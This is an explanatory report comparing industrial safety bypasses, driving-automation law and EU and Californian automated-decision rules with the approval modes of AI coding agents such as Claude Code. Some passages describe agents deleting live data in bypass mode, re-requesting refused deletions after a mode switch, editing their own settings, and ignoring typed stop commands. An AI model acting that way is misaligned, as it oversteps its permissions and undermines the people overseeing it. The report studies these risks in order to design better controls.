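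The operator decides less in each successive mode, but manual mode is not always the riskiest or the safest. If the level sensor fails and shows an almost empty tank, cascade control will close the valve and the tank may overflow. An operator who notices the fault should switch to manual.

A badly designed switch from manual to automatic can make the valve jump. Suppose the controller uses this formula:

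valve opening (%) = stored term + 5 × (target flow − measured flow)

The operator has the valve at 40%, which gives 18 litres a second. The controller still has a target of 20 and a stored term of 60 from the last time it ran in automatic. When the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps from 40% to 70% (60 + 5 × 2), and the surge may disrupt the equipment the tank feeds.

To prevent this, the controller keeps recalculating the stored term while the loop is in manual. Here it would set the term to 30, so the first automatic opening would be 30 + 10 = 40%. It would then raise the term gradually until the flow reached 20. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Cascade needs it too, because the level controller has to start from the target flow already in use.

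Bumpless transfer prevents a sudden change when the controller switches modes, but it does not ensure that the target is correct. If the target of 20 litres a second is left over from yesterday and no longer applies, the valve will move gradually to the wrong position.

The Patriot battery that destroyed the F-18 had no such safeguard, so a false target was still present when its launchers came off standby. A danger can also persist when an AI agent changes modes. If the photo company's engineer refuses a deletion in Manual mode and later turns on bypass mode for another job, the agent can request the same deletion again, and this time it will run. A harness could prevent that by keeping earlier refusals in force until the user lifts them.

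The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a tank at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. Its level controller was meant to run in automatic, but the outflow in that mode was so slow that the outlet pipe kept clogging. Operators instead left the controller in manual, let the tank fill to its upper limit and then emptied it faster. The change was sensible, but nobody revised the written procedure, so anyone who relied on it would have been wrong about which mode the controller was in.

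### Selectors that lock

European machinery law has a rule specifically about modes. It appears in the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) and, in nearly the same words, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 2027. It covers machines whose modes need different protective measures or working procedures, and it has three main requirements:

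- The machine must have a mode selector that locks in each position, or another method that reserves certain functions for certain operators.
- Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode.
- The selected mode must override all the others, except for the emergency stop.

The lock protects anyone relying on the machine to stay in the selected mode. A technician working inside a robot's fenced area can lock the robot in manual and keep the key, so that a colleague outside cannot start the automatic programme. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is an administrator disabling auto and bypass modes. Plan mode would probably not meet the second requirement, because its label is unreliable.

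An emergency stop must work in every mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. If linked machines would still be dangerous, the stop controls must be able to stop them too. Summer Yue's typed commands to OpenClaw did not meet the first requirement, because they failed to stop the agent. Killing the agent's processes worked, but it might not have been enough if the agent had already handed a long deletion job to a cloud service.

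The European Union also requires a control with several functions to display clearly which action it will perform and, where necessary, to require confirmation. A machine designer applying this rule to Claude Code would have to consider whether the Shift+Tab shortcut should require confirmation before it approves a plan.

Manufacturers must design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. This is stricter than the Pentagon's exemptions, which depend on intended use alone. An agent provider following the machinery approach would assume that some people will use bypass mode on live data, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

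### Working with the guards open

Some jobs require a person to work near moving parts with a guard open, for example to teach a robot a new path. The regulation allows this if the mode selector does all of the following at once:

- disables every other mode;
- lets dangerous parts move only while the operator keeps holding a control;
- allows movement only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevents hazards from linked sequences of movements;
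- prevents anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by triggering a sensor.

If a design cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, turns these conditions into specific limits. In manual reduced-speed mode, the robot's tool moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The operator also holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while it is in the middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person might do either.

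On a machine like this, the switch that removes one protection also adds others. Claude Code's bypass mode removes the reviewer without narrowing the agent's permissions. A provider could apply the machinery rule by allowing bypass mode only in a sandbox with no access to live data.

Reduced speed would be a poor rule to apply to AI agents. It gives a person time to step away from a robot arm, but slowing an agent down helps only if somebody is reading its commands. Limiting how many files the agent can delete, or requiring it to work on copies of them, would better serve the rule's purpose.

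The regulation also addresses why people defeat guards. Guards must be hard to bypass, but they must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and, if possible, let workers do essential maintenance without removing them. By the same standard, approval prompts that interrupt harmless work are too obstructive, which helps to explain why so many users turn them off.

### Bypassing a safety function

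Many process plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On the tank, one function might close the inlet when the level gets too high. A bypass stops that function from acting while the plant keeps running. Plants need bypasses for start-up, repairs and tests. For example, testing the high-level sensor without a bypass would close the inlet.

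The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky* quotes its requirements at length. Elliott is a marketing director at Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, so his quotations from the standard are more useful than his case for buying a new product. This table applies the standard and usual practice to a two-hour sensor test.

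| Practice | On the tank | Nearest counterpart in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the bypass | A supervisor approves it, and a key or password protects the switch | An administrator can disable bypass mode, but where it is allowed the engineer can turn it on alone |
| Limit its duration | Operators know the maximum time allowed | The mode normally lasts until the user leaves it or the session ends |
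| Display and log it | The control room sees that the function is off, and a log records who turned it off | The terminal shows the mode, but a phone following the session may not |
| Compensate for it | An operator watches a second level gauge, ready to close the inlet | The company can narrow the agent's permissions, but the mode does not require it |
| Remove it | The technician restores the function and a colleague checks | The user switches back, or starts a new session in a stricter mode |

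The requirement to compensate is the most demanding. Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. A supervisor's signature is not enough. If the photo company followed the same rule, nobody could turn on bypass mode until the company had identified what would protect the live photos.

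The standard is less strict about enforcing the time limit. Operators must know the maximum time a bypass may last, but a note only suggests that designers consider enforcing it automatically and limiting the number of simultaneous bypasses. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, advises that no device should stay in bypass indefinitely. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, recommends a management system to ensure staff remove each bypass once it is no longer needed.

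If the level reading is above the limit when a bypass is removed, the system will close the inlet at once. Elliott describes software that refuses to remove the bypass then, to avoid an accidental shutdown. This also keeps the protection off when the tank may really be too full, so an operator first has to check whether the reading is correct.

### How bypasses contributed to the Bayer explosion

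The Bayer tank that operators had kept in manual was a "residue treater", which broke down leftover methomyl, a chemical used in insecticides, in hot solvent. The reaction releases heat, so it was safe only if the methomyl entered a large volume of solvent that was already hot and circulating. Automatic checks called interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the solvent met these conditions.

The heater was too weak to bring the solvent to the minimum temperature of 135 °C, so some operators had got into the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock during start-up. They opened the valve by hand when the solvent was nearly hot enough, and the reaction heated it the rest of the way. On 28 August 2008, during the first start-up after Bayer had replaced the tank and upgraded the control system, operators used the same bypass in very different conditions.

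| | Earlier start-ups with the bypass | 28 August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent already in the tank | Filled to the starting level | Almost none |
| Temperature when feeding began | Within about 5 to 10 °C of the minimum | No preheating, and still only 60 to 65 °C some 14 hours later |
| Methomyl in the feed | Typically about 22% | As much as 40% |

A second interlock, which checked that the liquid was circulating, was also off because programmers had left it bypassed. The operator opened the feed valve at about 4 a.m. That evening the methomyl began to decompose faster than the tank could release the heat and gas. At 10:33 p.m. the tank exploded, fatally injuring two employees whom control room staff had sent to find out why its pressure was rising. The authorities told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

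To prevent this kind of bypass, Bayer required a password that operators did not have. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could turn off troublesome protections during start-up. The interlocks, though enforced in principle, therefore depended in practice on operators choosing not to turn them off.

In its 2005 hazard review, Bayer assumed that the interlocks would work in every operating mode and concluded that the tank needed no further protection. The Board later recommended that such reviews specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards. For an AI agent, this means assessing the most autonomous mode it can be switched to.

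The Board found several causes besides the bypasses. Operators lacked training on the new control system, engineers had not tested the equipment properly, and nobody had acted on laboratory results showing too much methomyl. The Board concluded that a proper handover between shifts would probably have prevented the accident. Interlocks matter most in these conditions because they still work when people are tired, distracted or misinformed.

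### Reviewing a change before it takes effect

Plants use a procedure called management of change to catch new dangers in advance. Before changing equipment, software or a procedure, the company describes the change, assesses its effect on safety, updates the instructions, trains the staff and has someone authorise it. A pre-startup review then checks that these steps were completed.

Bayer used this procedure to replace the old tank with a stainless steel one of almost identical design, which did not contribute to the accident. It handled the new control system much less well. A reviewer ticked "yes" when asked whether the operating procedures covered the change, although nobody had finished revising them. The new screens also showed some quantities in different units, and one operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing". Operators stuck paper conversion charts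 to their desks, but some charts were still missing on the day of the explosion.

Customers should have reviewed Claude Code's change of default in this way. A company with a management-of-change procedure would have held the update back until it had checked which sessions would start in auto mode and told its engineers.

Agent products change so often that reviewing every update this thoroughly would be impractical. A company could reserve the procedure for updates that affect who approves an action, how sessions enter or leave a mode, or what the agent can access. Some changes would still go unreviewed, because a provider can alter a model or a setting on its own servers without the customer installing anything.

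The new machinery regulation will help investigators reconstruct changes. Machines will have to collect evidence of any intervention in their software or configuration, whether legitimate or not, and keep logs of certain interventions and safety-software versions for five years. The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Turning a built-in selector from one mode to another would not count, so a law for AI agents that borrowed this definition would not cover most changes of mode.

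### A key left in the programming position

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which press reports place in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute. The controllers had a physical key switch that allowed changes to their program in the "program" position and blocked them in the "run" position.

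Dragos, a security company that found the malicious software in November 2017, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the key had been left in the program position while the plant was operating. The US government's advisory, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, confirms that the software could not deliver its payload unless the key was in that position.

Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, blamed human error. It had an interest in doing so, and Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats* reports that the attack also exploited a flaw in an older model. But Dragos found that the attack did not rely on an inherent vulnerability in the product. Either way, turning the key to the run position would have been a strong defence. The safety system did detect an anomaly and shut the plant down safely.

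The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in the program position, and told plants to remove and secure the key. The alarm matters because a key can stay in the wrong position for months without affecting production. Claude Code has a similar hidden state when bypass mode is available but not switched on. An administrator following the Canadian advice would look for sessions in that state as well as those already in bypass mode.

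A physical key also has an advantage over the settings files that Claude Code's agent can edit in bypass mode, because software cannot turn it. Neither an attacker on the network nor an AI agent can move it from run to program. The closest equivalent is a limit that an administrator sets in another system, from an account the agent cannot reach.

### AI in the control room

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is for organisations that run essential services and covers adding AI to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The main risks the agencies name include AI bypassing safety processes and model drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the plant it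 describes.

Management of change begins when somebody proposes a change, so it can miss drift. A model can become less accurate because the plant has aged or its raw materials have changed, even if nobody has touched the software. Plants that use such models therefore need regular checks as well as reviews of planned changes. A reviewer model in an agent product also needs both, because its results may get worse as people give the agent new kinds of work.

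The European Union adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

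A "defined task and movement space" is much easier to specify for a robot arm than for an AI agent. The arm has a known reach, and a valve can only open, close or stop somewhere in between. Bayer's reviewers could divide their whole process into 37 parts and consider what might go wrong in each, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board still judged their 12 days of meetings too short. Nobody could list everything that might go wrong with an agent that writes its own commands, because the possible commands are practically unlimited.

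Interlocks also depend on measurements. The one at Bayer required a temperature reading, which a sensor could supply. To protect the photo company in the same way, a harness would need data on whether a file belonged to a live customer, and nothing in the test database indicated this. A reviewer model can try to infer it but may be wrong.

The comparison with plants works better when a company gives its agent a few narrow tools instead of a general command line. A tool that deletes test files could check each file's location and block the deletion of anything in the live store. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also cites an industry standard that recommends keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controls. For the photo company, the cloud store could serve as that separate system by blocking deletions from the agent's account, whatever mode the engineer had chosen.

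## How does traffic law divide responsibility between driver and system?

Some cars can switch between human and automated driving, and German and British legislators have made a driver's legal duties depend on which is in use. The usual scale for such cars comes from the engineering association SAE International. It runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a competent person could. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, describes the levels that matter here:

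- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to intervene at any moment.
- **Level 3:** the driver can stop watching while the system drives, but has to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

### Germany lets the driver look away

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to let drivers hand control to automated driving systems (Library of Congress, 2021). Under section 1a of the current Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2003, last amended May 2026), a person who turns on a Level 3 system and uses it to drive is still legally the driver, even while the system is steering.

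Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay in two situations: when the system issues a takeover request, and when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer hold. For example, a driver can't keep using a motorway system on a country road just because it hasn't issued a takeover request.

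The second duty is awkward, because someone who is allowed to look away may miss the change that requires them to look back. The word "obvious" limits the duty, but courts have to decide what a driver reading a newspaper should have noticed. The manufacturer, in turn, must provide a system that recognises when the driver is needed, asks early enough, warns against improper use and always lets the driver override it.

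The mode has less effect on whether a victim is compensated. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without fault, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. German law also presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The mode therefore matters most afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover money from the manufacturer. According to the parliament's research service, such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data.

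These rules have had little use. German authorities approved two Level 3 systems, one from Mercedes-Benz for speeds up to 95 km/h and one from BMW for up to 60 km/h. Each added about €6,000 to the price of a car. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping the systems, citing high costs and weak demand. Nobody has published how many cars had them.

### Britain gives the person a different role

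In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge. A person has this role when an authorised feature of the right kind is engaged and they are in the car and able to take control but aren't controlling it. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from how the car drives. If the car ran a red light, for example, the user-in-charge would normally be immune from prosecution. They would still be responsible for keeping the car roadworthy and taking over when asked, as the road safety group PACTS (2024) explains.

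The car issues a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. Germany instead requires the driver to respond "without delay", although the system must prompt the driver early enough to make that possible.

The law assigns the responsibility removed from the driver to a named company. Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which may be its manufacturer or developer. This company is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The government's authorisation must specify how people turn each feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances the car passes the test, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

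The immunity covers only criminal law. Insurers pay civil claims under a 2018 Act, as the law firm CMS explains in its guide to the new Act. Anyone who relies on the immunity also carries a burden of proof, so a driver without a reliable record of which mode the vehicle was in could struggle to claim it.

British drivers can't rely on the immunity yet. On 1 January 2026 the government widened the offence of tampering with vehicles to cover self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May. Neither step included the immunity, and Carrilho (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, still expected full implementation in September.

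### What the car records

Section 63a of the German Act requires a Level 3 car to store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the car asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Traffic authorities can request the data, and the keeper must arrange for its release to anyone who needs it for a claim over an accident involving the car.

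UN Regulation 157, the international standard under which Germany approved both Level 3 systems, requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It stores these events, among others:

- the driver turns the system on;
- the system switches off, with the reason, such as the driver pressing the off button or turning the wheel;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a planned exit, an unexpected event, a fault or an absent driver;
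- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce risk because the driver has not responded;
- the car detects a collision, or the system or vehicle fails seriously.

Each entry has a date and time. German law also requires the position, which the regulation does not. The reasons are especially useful because drivers can switch to manual driving for different causes. A driver who calmly presses the off button has chosen to take over, while one who grabs the wheel may be trying to avoid something the system missed.

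*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation from the UN group working on the recorders, says they are meant to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of both system and driver. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data could also help settle liability, but that this was not the main goal. That limit is sensible because a recorder can show that a driver took control six seconds after a request, but not whether a careful driver would have done so sooner.

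### Why the United States counts the last 30 seconds

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires the companies named in its Standing General Order to report certain crashes. The order covers both Level 2 systems and more automated ones. It applies if the system was engaged during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

Without the 30-second window, a system could steer a car into danger and switch off one second before impact, and the crash would look like the driver's alone. A manufacturer could even improve its crash figures by making its system switch off sooner. A car at 100 km/h covers about 830 metres in 30 seconds, so the window usually includes the moment when the danger arose.

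The window also includes some crashes that the system did nothing to cause, such as one where the driver took control 25 seconds before the crash and then made an unrelated mistake. Including them matters little for the order, which NHTSA says is meant to identify crashes that warrant follow-up, but it would be a serious problem if a court treated the window as a test of fault.

NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and has amended it three times, most recently in 2025. The 2023 amendment added a definition of "engaged" (Ballard Spahr, 2023). Companies now have five days to report crashes that meet the order's stricter criteria. In May 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) commented on NHTSA's proposal to extend and modify this data collection. NHTSA's notice from that month still includes the 30-second test.

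Suppose a Level 3 system asks its driver to take over because of roadworks. The driver takes the wheel six seconds later, and the car hits a barrier six seconds after that.

| Rule | How it would apply |
|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | The driver could look away until the request, then had to take over without delay. The car stored the time and place of both the request and the takeover. |
| British Act, once the immunity is in force | The person was the user-in-charge until they took the wheel, six seconds before the crash. |
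| US reporting order | The system was engaged six seconds before the crash, so the manufacturer must report it if it meets the other criteria. |

A court would still have to decide whether the driver reacted too slowly or the system asked too late.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

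In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury heard public claims that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made about Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the judge rejected Tesla's later objection to this evidence. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the speed. So even in a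 car, knowing which mode was on may not settle who was controlling what.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case is listed as pending in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million but leave Tesla's share of the blame unchanged.

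The jury put most of the blame on McGee for failing to supervise, but it also held Tesla responsible for its own part. The verdict may not stand, and it is only one jury's decision under Florida law, but it shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not automatically clear the manufacturer. An agent provider that tells users to check every command could face a similar argument, especially if it has evidence that users approve most of the dangerous ones.

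### How far the comparison with agents goes

A Level 2 driver has less control over each action than the photo company's engineer had in configuration A, because the driver watches and intervenes rather than approving each turn of the wheel. The driver is more like an engineer who watches an agent in bypass mode and can interrupt it. Level 3 is more like Claude Code's auto mode, where the user can do something else until the reviewer model has blocked actions repeatedly and the approval prompts return.

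German law can identify the driver as the person who turned on the system. At the photo company, Anthropic may have set the default, an administrator may have left it unchanged, and the engineer may only have opened a project. Several people might also give the same agent instructions. A rule that copied Germany's would have to specify whether starting a session counts as turning on the agent's mode. Counting it would be unfair if the screen didn't make the mode clear.

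Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job. If one sub-agent needs approval and another doesn't, there is no single answer to who was in control at 2:20 p.m. A useful record would have to show the mode for each tool call, as the chapter on audits explains.

The British immunity would be especially risky to copy. It depends on a government test of the car, an authorisation that covers particular circumstances and a company that accepts responsibility. No regulator certifies that a coding agent can safely clean up test databases. If the law excused engineers whenever auto mode was on, without those protections, the photo company's customers could have nobody to hold responsible. Users of agents also have no equivalent of compulsory car insurance to pay victims first.

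A company could define its own permitted area, such as "test systems only", but the photo agent could leave that area much less noticeably than a car leaves a motorway. Nothing visible would change, and to the engineer, the live photos looked like part of the test system.

Agents have an advantage over cars when handing control to a human. A car at motorway speed can't wait long for its driver to take over, but a harness can usually hold a tool call until someone has read it properly. The exceptions are jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving live data between databases.

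Another European rule would transfer well to agents. Some Level 4 vehicles also have a driver's seat and a manual mode, and the European Union lets them switch between manual and fully automated driving only while stationary. The equivalent for an agent would be to allow mode changes only when no tool call is waiting for approval. Claude Code's "Yes, and switch to auto mode" option would break that rule.

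The 30-second window needs more adaptation. The photo company might not discover its loss for weeks, so counting back from the discovery would be useless. Counting back from the deletion could also miss the cause. Suppose the agent writes a faulty clean-up script in auto mode, and an hour later the engineer switches to Manual and approves the single command that runs it. The log would show that a person approved the deletion, although the agent made the mistake while nobody was watching. A reporting rule for agents should therefore cover the whole job, including the modes in which the agent prepared the final action.

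## Which laws already treat human-approved and unapproved AI decisions differently?

Privacy law distinguished between human and machine decisions long before there were commercial AI agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, and California has adopted a similar rule. Human approval matters much less under the EU's AI Act. Only some of the relevant texts are binding on companies; the rest are advisory.

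| Text | Status in December 2026 | What a person's approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Can take a decision outside the ban, if the person really decides |
| California's automated-decision rules | Binding, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Takes a decision outside the rules, if the reviewer meets three conditions |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, but they apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Very little, except in biometric identification |
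| European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Non-binding draft | Cannot make a high-risk system low-risk by itself |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary guidance | Recommended at defined points |
| US work on agent standards | Voluntary, at an early stage | Nothing yet |

Suppose a retailer operating in Germany and California buys a recruitment agent. The agent reads applications, compares them with the job description, picks out unsuitable candidates and drafts their rejection emails. A recruiter approves each email before it goes out. When applications pile up before Christmas, the retailer changes the setting so that the agent sends the emails without approval.

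### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits wholly automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. The retailer's agent therefore falls under Article 22 once it sends rejections itself.

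An AI recruiting agent may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even while a recruiter approves every email. The main authority is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had calculated a score predicting whether a woman would repay her debts, and she had been unable to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank chose whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

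Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, traces this conclusion to two arguments. The first rests on the referring German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second concerns the right of anyone subject to an automated decision to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, OQ could not have used this right against SCHUFA, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

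An approval step therefore does little to keep a decision outside Article 22 if the approver nearly always follows the machine. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment this way, arguing that the involvement of bank staff made no difference because they were following the scores. But the case concerned a score that one company sent to another, not an employee approving an agent's work, and the judgment sets no percentage at which following a score becomes "drawing strongly" on it. A court would have to decide, as a question of fact, how closely the retailer's recruiter follows the agent.

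The judgment also places the duty on the credit agency and not just on the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. A job platform that scored candidates and sold the scores to employers would be in a similar position to SCHUFA. If the retailer's supplier only runs the agent on the retailer's instructions, the retailer would probably bear the duty alone.

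According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means it applies even if no applicant objects. So the retailer cannot reject applicants automatically and wait for complaints.

Replacing the recruiter with a reviewer model would not avoid Article 22 either. One AI model checking another is still automated processing, so a mode like Claude Code's auto mode counts as having no human approval under the article. A reviewer model may catch more mistakes than a tired recruiter, but whether Article 22 applies depends on a person taking part, not on accuracy.

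### California's test of the reviewer

California's rules come from the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, and apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it by using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the definition of that phrase. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

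- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who sees only a draft email and an approve button would fail the second condition, because the application is relevant information the recruiter hasn't seen. A junior recruiter who is allowed to approve rejections but not overturn them would fail the third.

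The European and Californian tests can produce different results for the same recruiter. Suppose the agent recommends 400 rejections:

| What the recruiter does | Rejections overturned | Human involvement in California? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through without opening the applications | 2 | No | Probably |
| Understands the agent's assessments, reads every application and usually agrees | 2 | Yes | Uncertain, because the agent's view decides almost every case |
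| Does not understand the assessments and overturns some on instinct | 80 | No | Probably not |

California's test better separates the first two recruiters, who differ only in how carefully they work. It is also harder to check, because a log shows how many rejections a recruiter overturned but not whether they understood the assessments. People often approve dangerous commands without noticing the danger, so a company would be unwise to assume that its reviewers pass.

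If they fail, the business must notify people before using the technology for a significant decision, let them opt out (with exceptions) and give them access to information about how it used the technology (Mayer Brown, 2026). Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, and those that adopt it later must comply from the start. Employers covered by the state's privacy act must also carry out detailed risk assessments if they make employment decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to the employment law firm Littler.

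California allows fully automated decisions subject to these duties, whereas Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies. The retailer could therefore switch its agent to automatic sending in California after giving the required notices, but the same setting could be unlawful in Germany. If it uses one configuration for both places, it effectively has to follow the German rule.

### Under the AI Act, purpose comes before mode

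The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

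A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, marketing and technical documents before any customer chooses whether to require human approval. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether an intended purpose falls under Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but on this point they follow the Act's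 wording closely.

If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Terms of service that say "not for recruitment" would not be enough if the provider's advertisements showed the agent sorting job applications.

Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that only perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document the reasons. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work.

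In the draft's recruitment examples, human approval makes little difference to whether a system is high-risk. Systems that schedule interviews or email applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived are exempt, because they don't affect anyone's chances. A system that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use its ranking as a main input. Background checks that produce risk scores are also high-risk, even though a person formally reviews the results.

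The retailer's agent picks out the unsuitable candidates, so it is high-risk with or without human approval. If the recruiter chose whom to reject and the agent only wrote and sent the emails, the agent would probably be exempt, even if it sent them unattended. The supplier cannot obtain this exemption by using one agent to assess candidates and another to send emails. The European Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

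### Oversight, deployer duties and logs

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

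Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a recruiter who monitors the agent and can stop it might be enough. But the article's reference to autonomy gives the supplier a reason to build stronger measures into the automatic mode. For example, that mode could hold each rejection for a day before sending it so that the recruiter can withdraw it, since reversing a rejection is not much use once the applicant has accepted another job.

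The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on CCTV with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for some police and border uses. When police use such a system on recorded footage to search for a suspect, they also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when initially identifying a suspect. They cannot rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms someone legally. European legislators could have made approval a condition of acting in recruitment too, but they did not.

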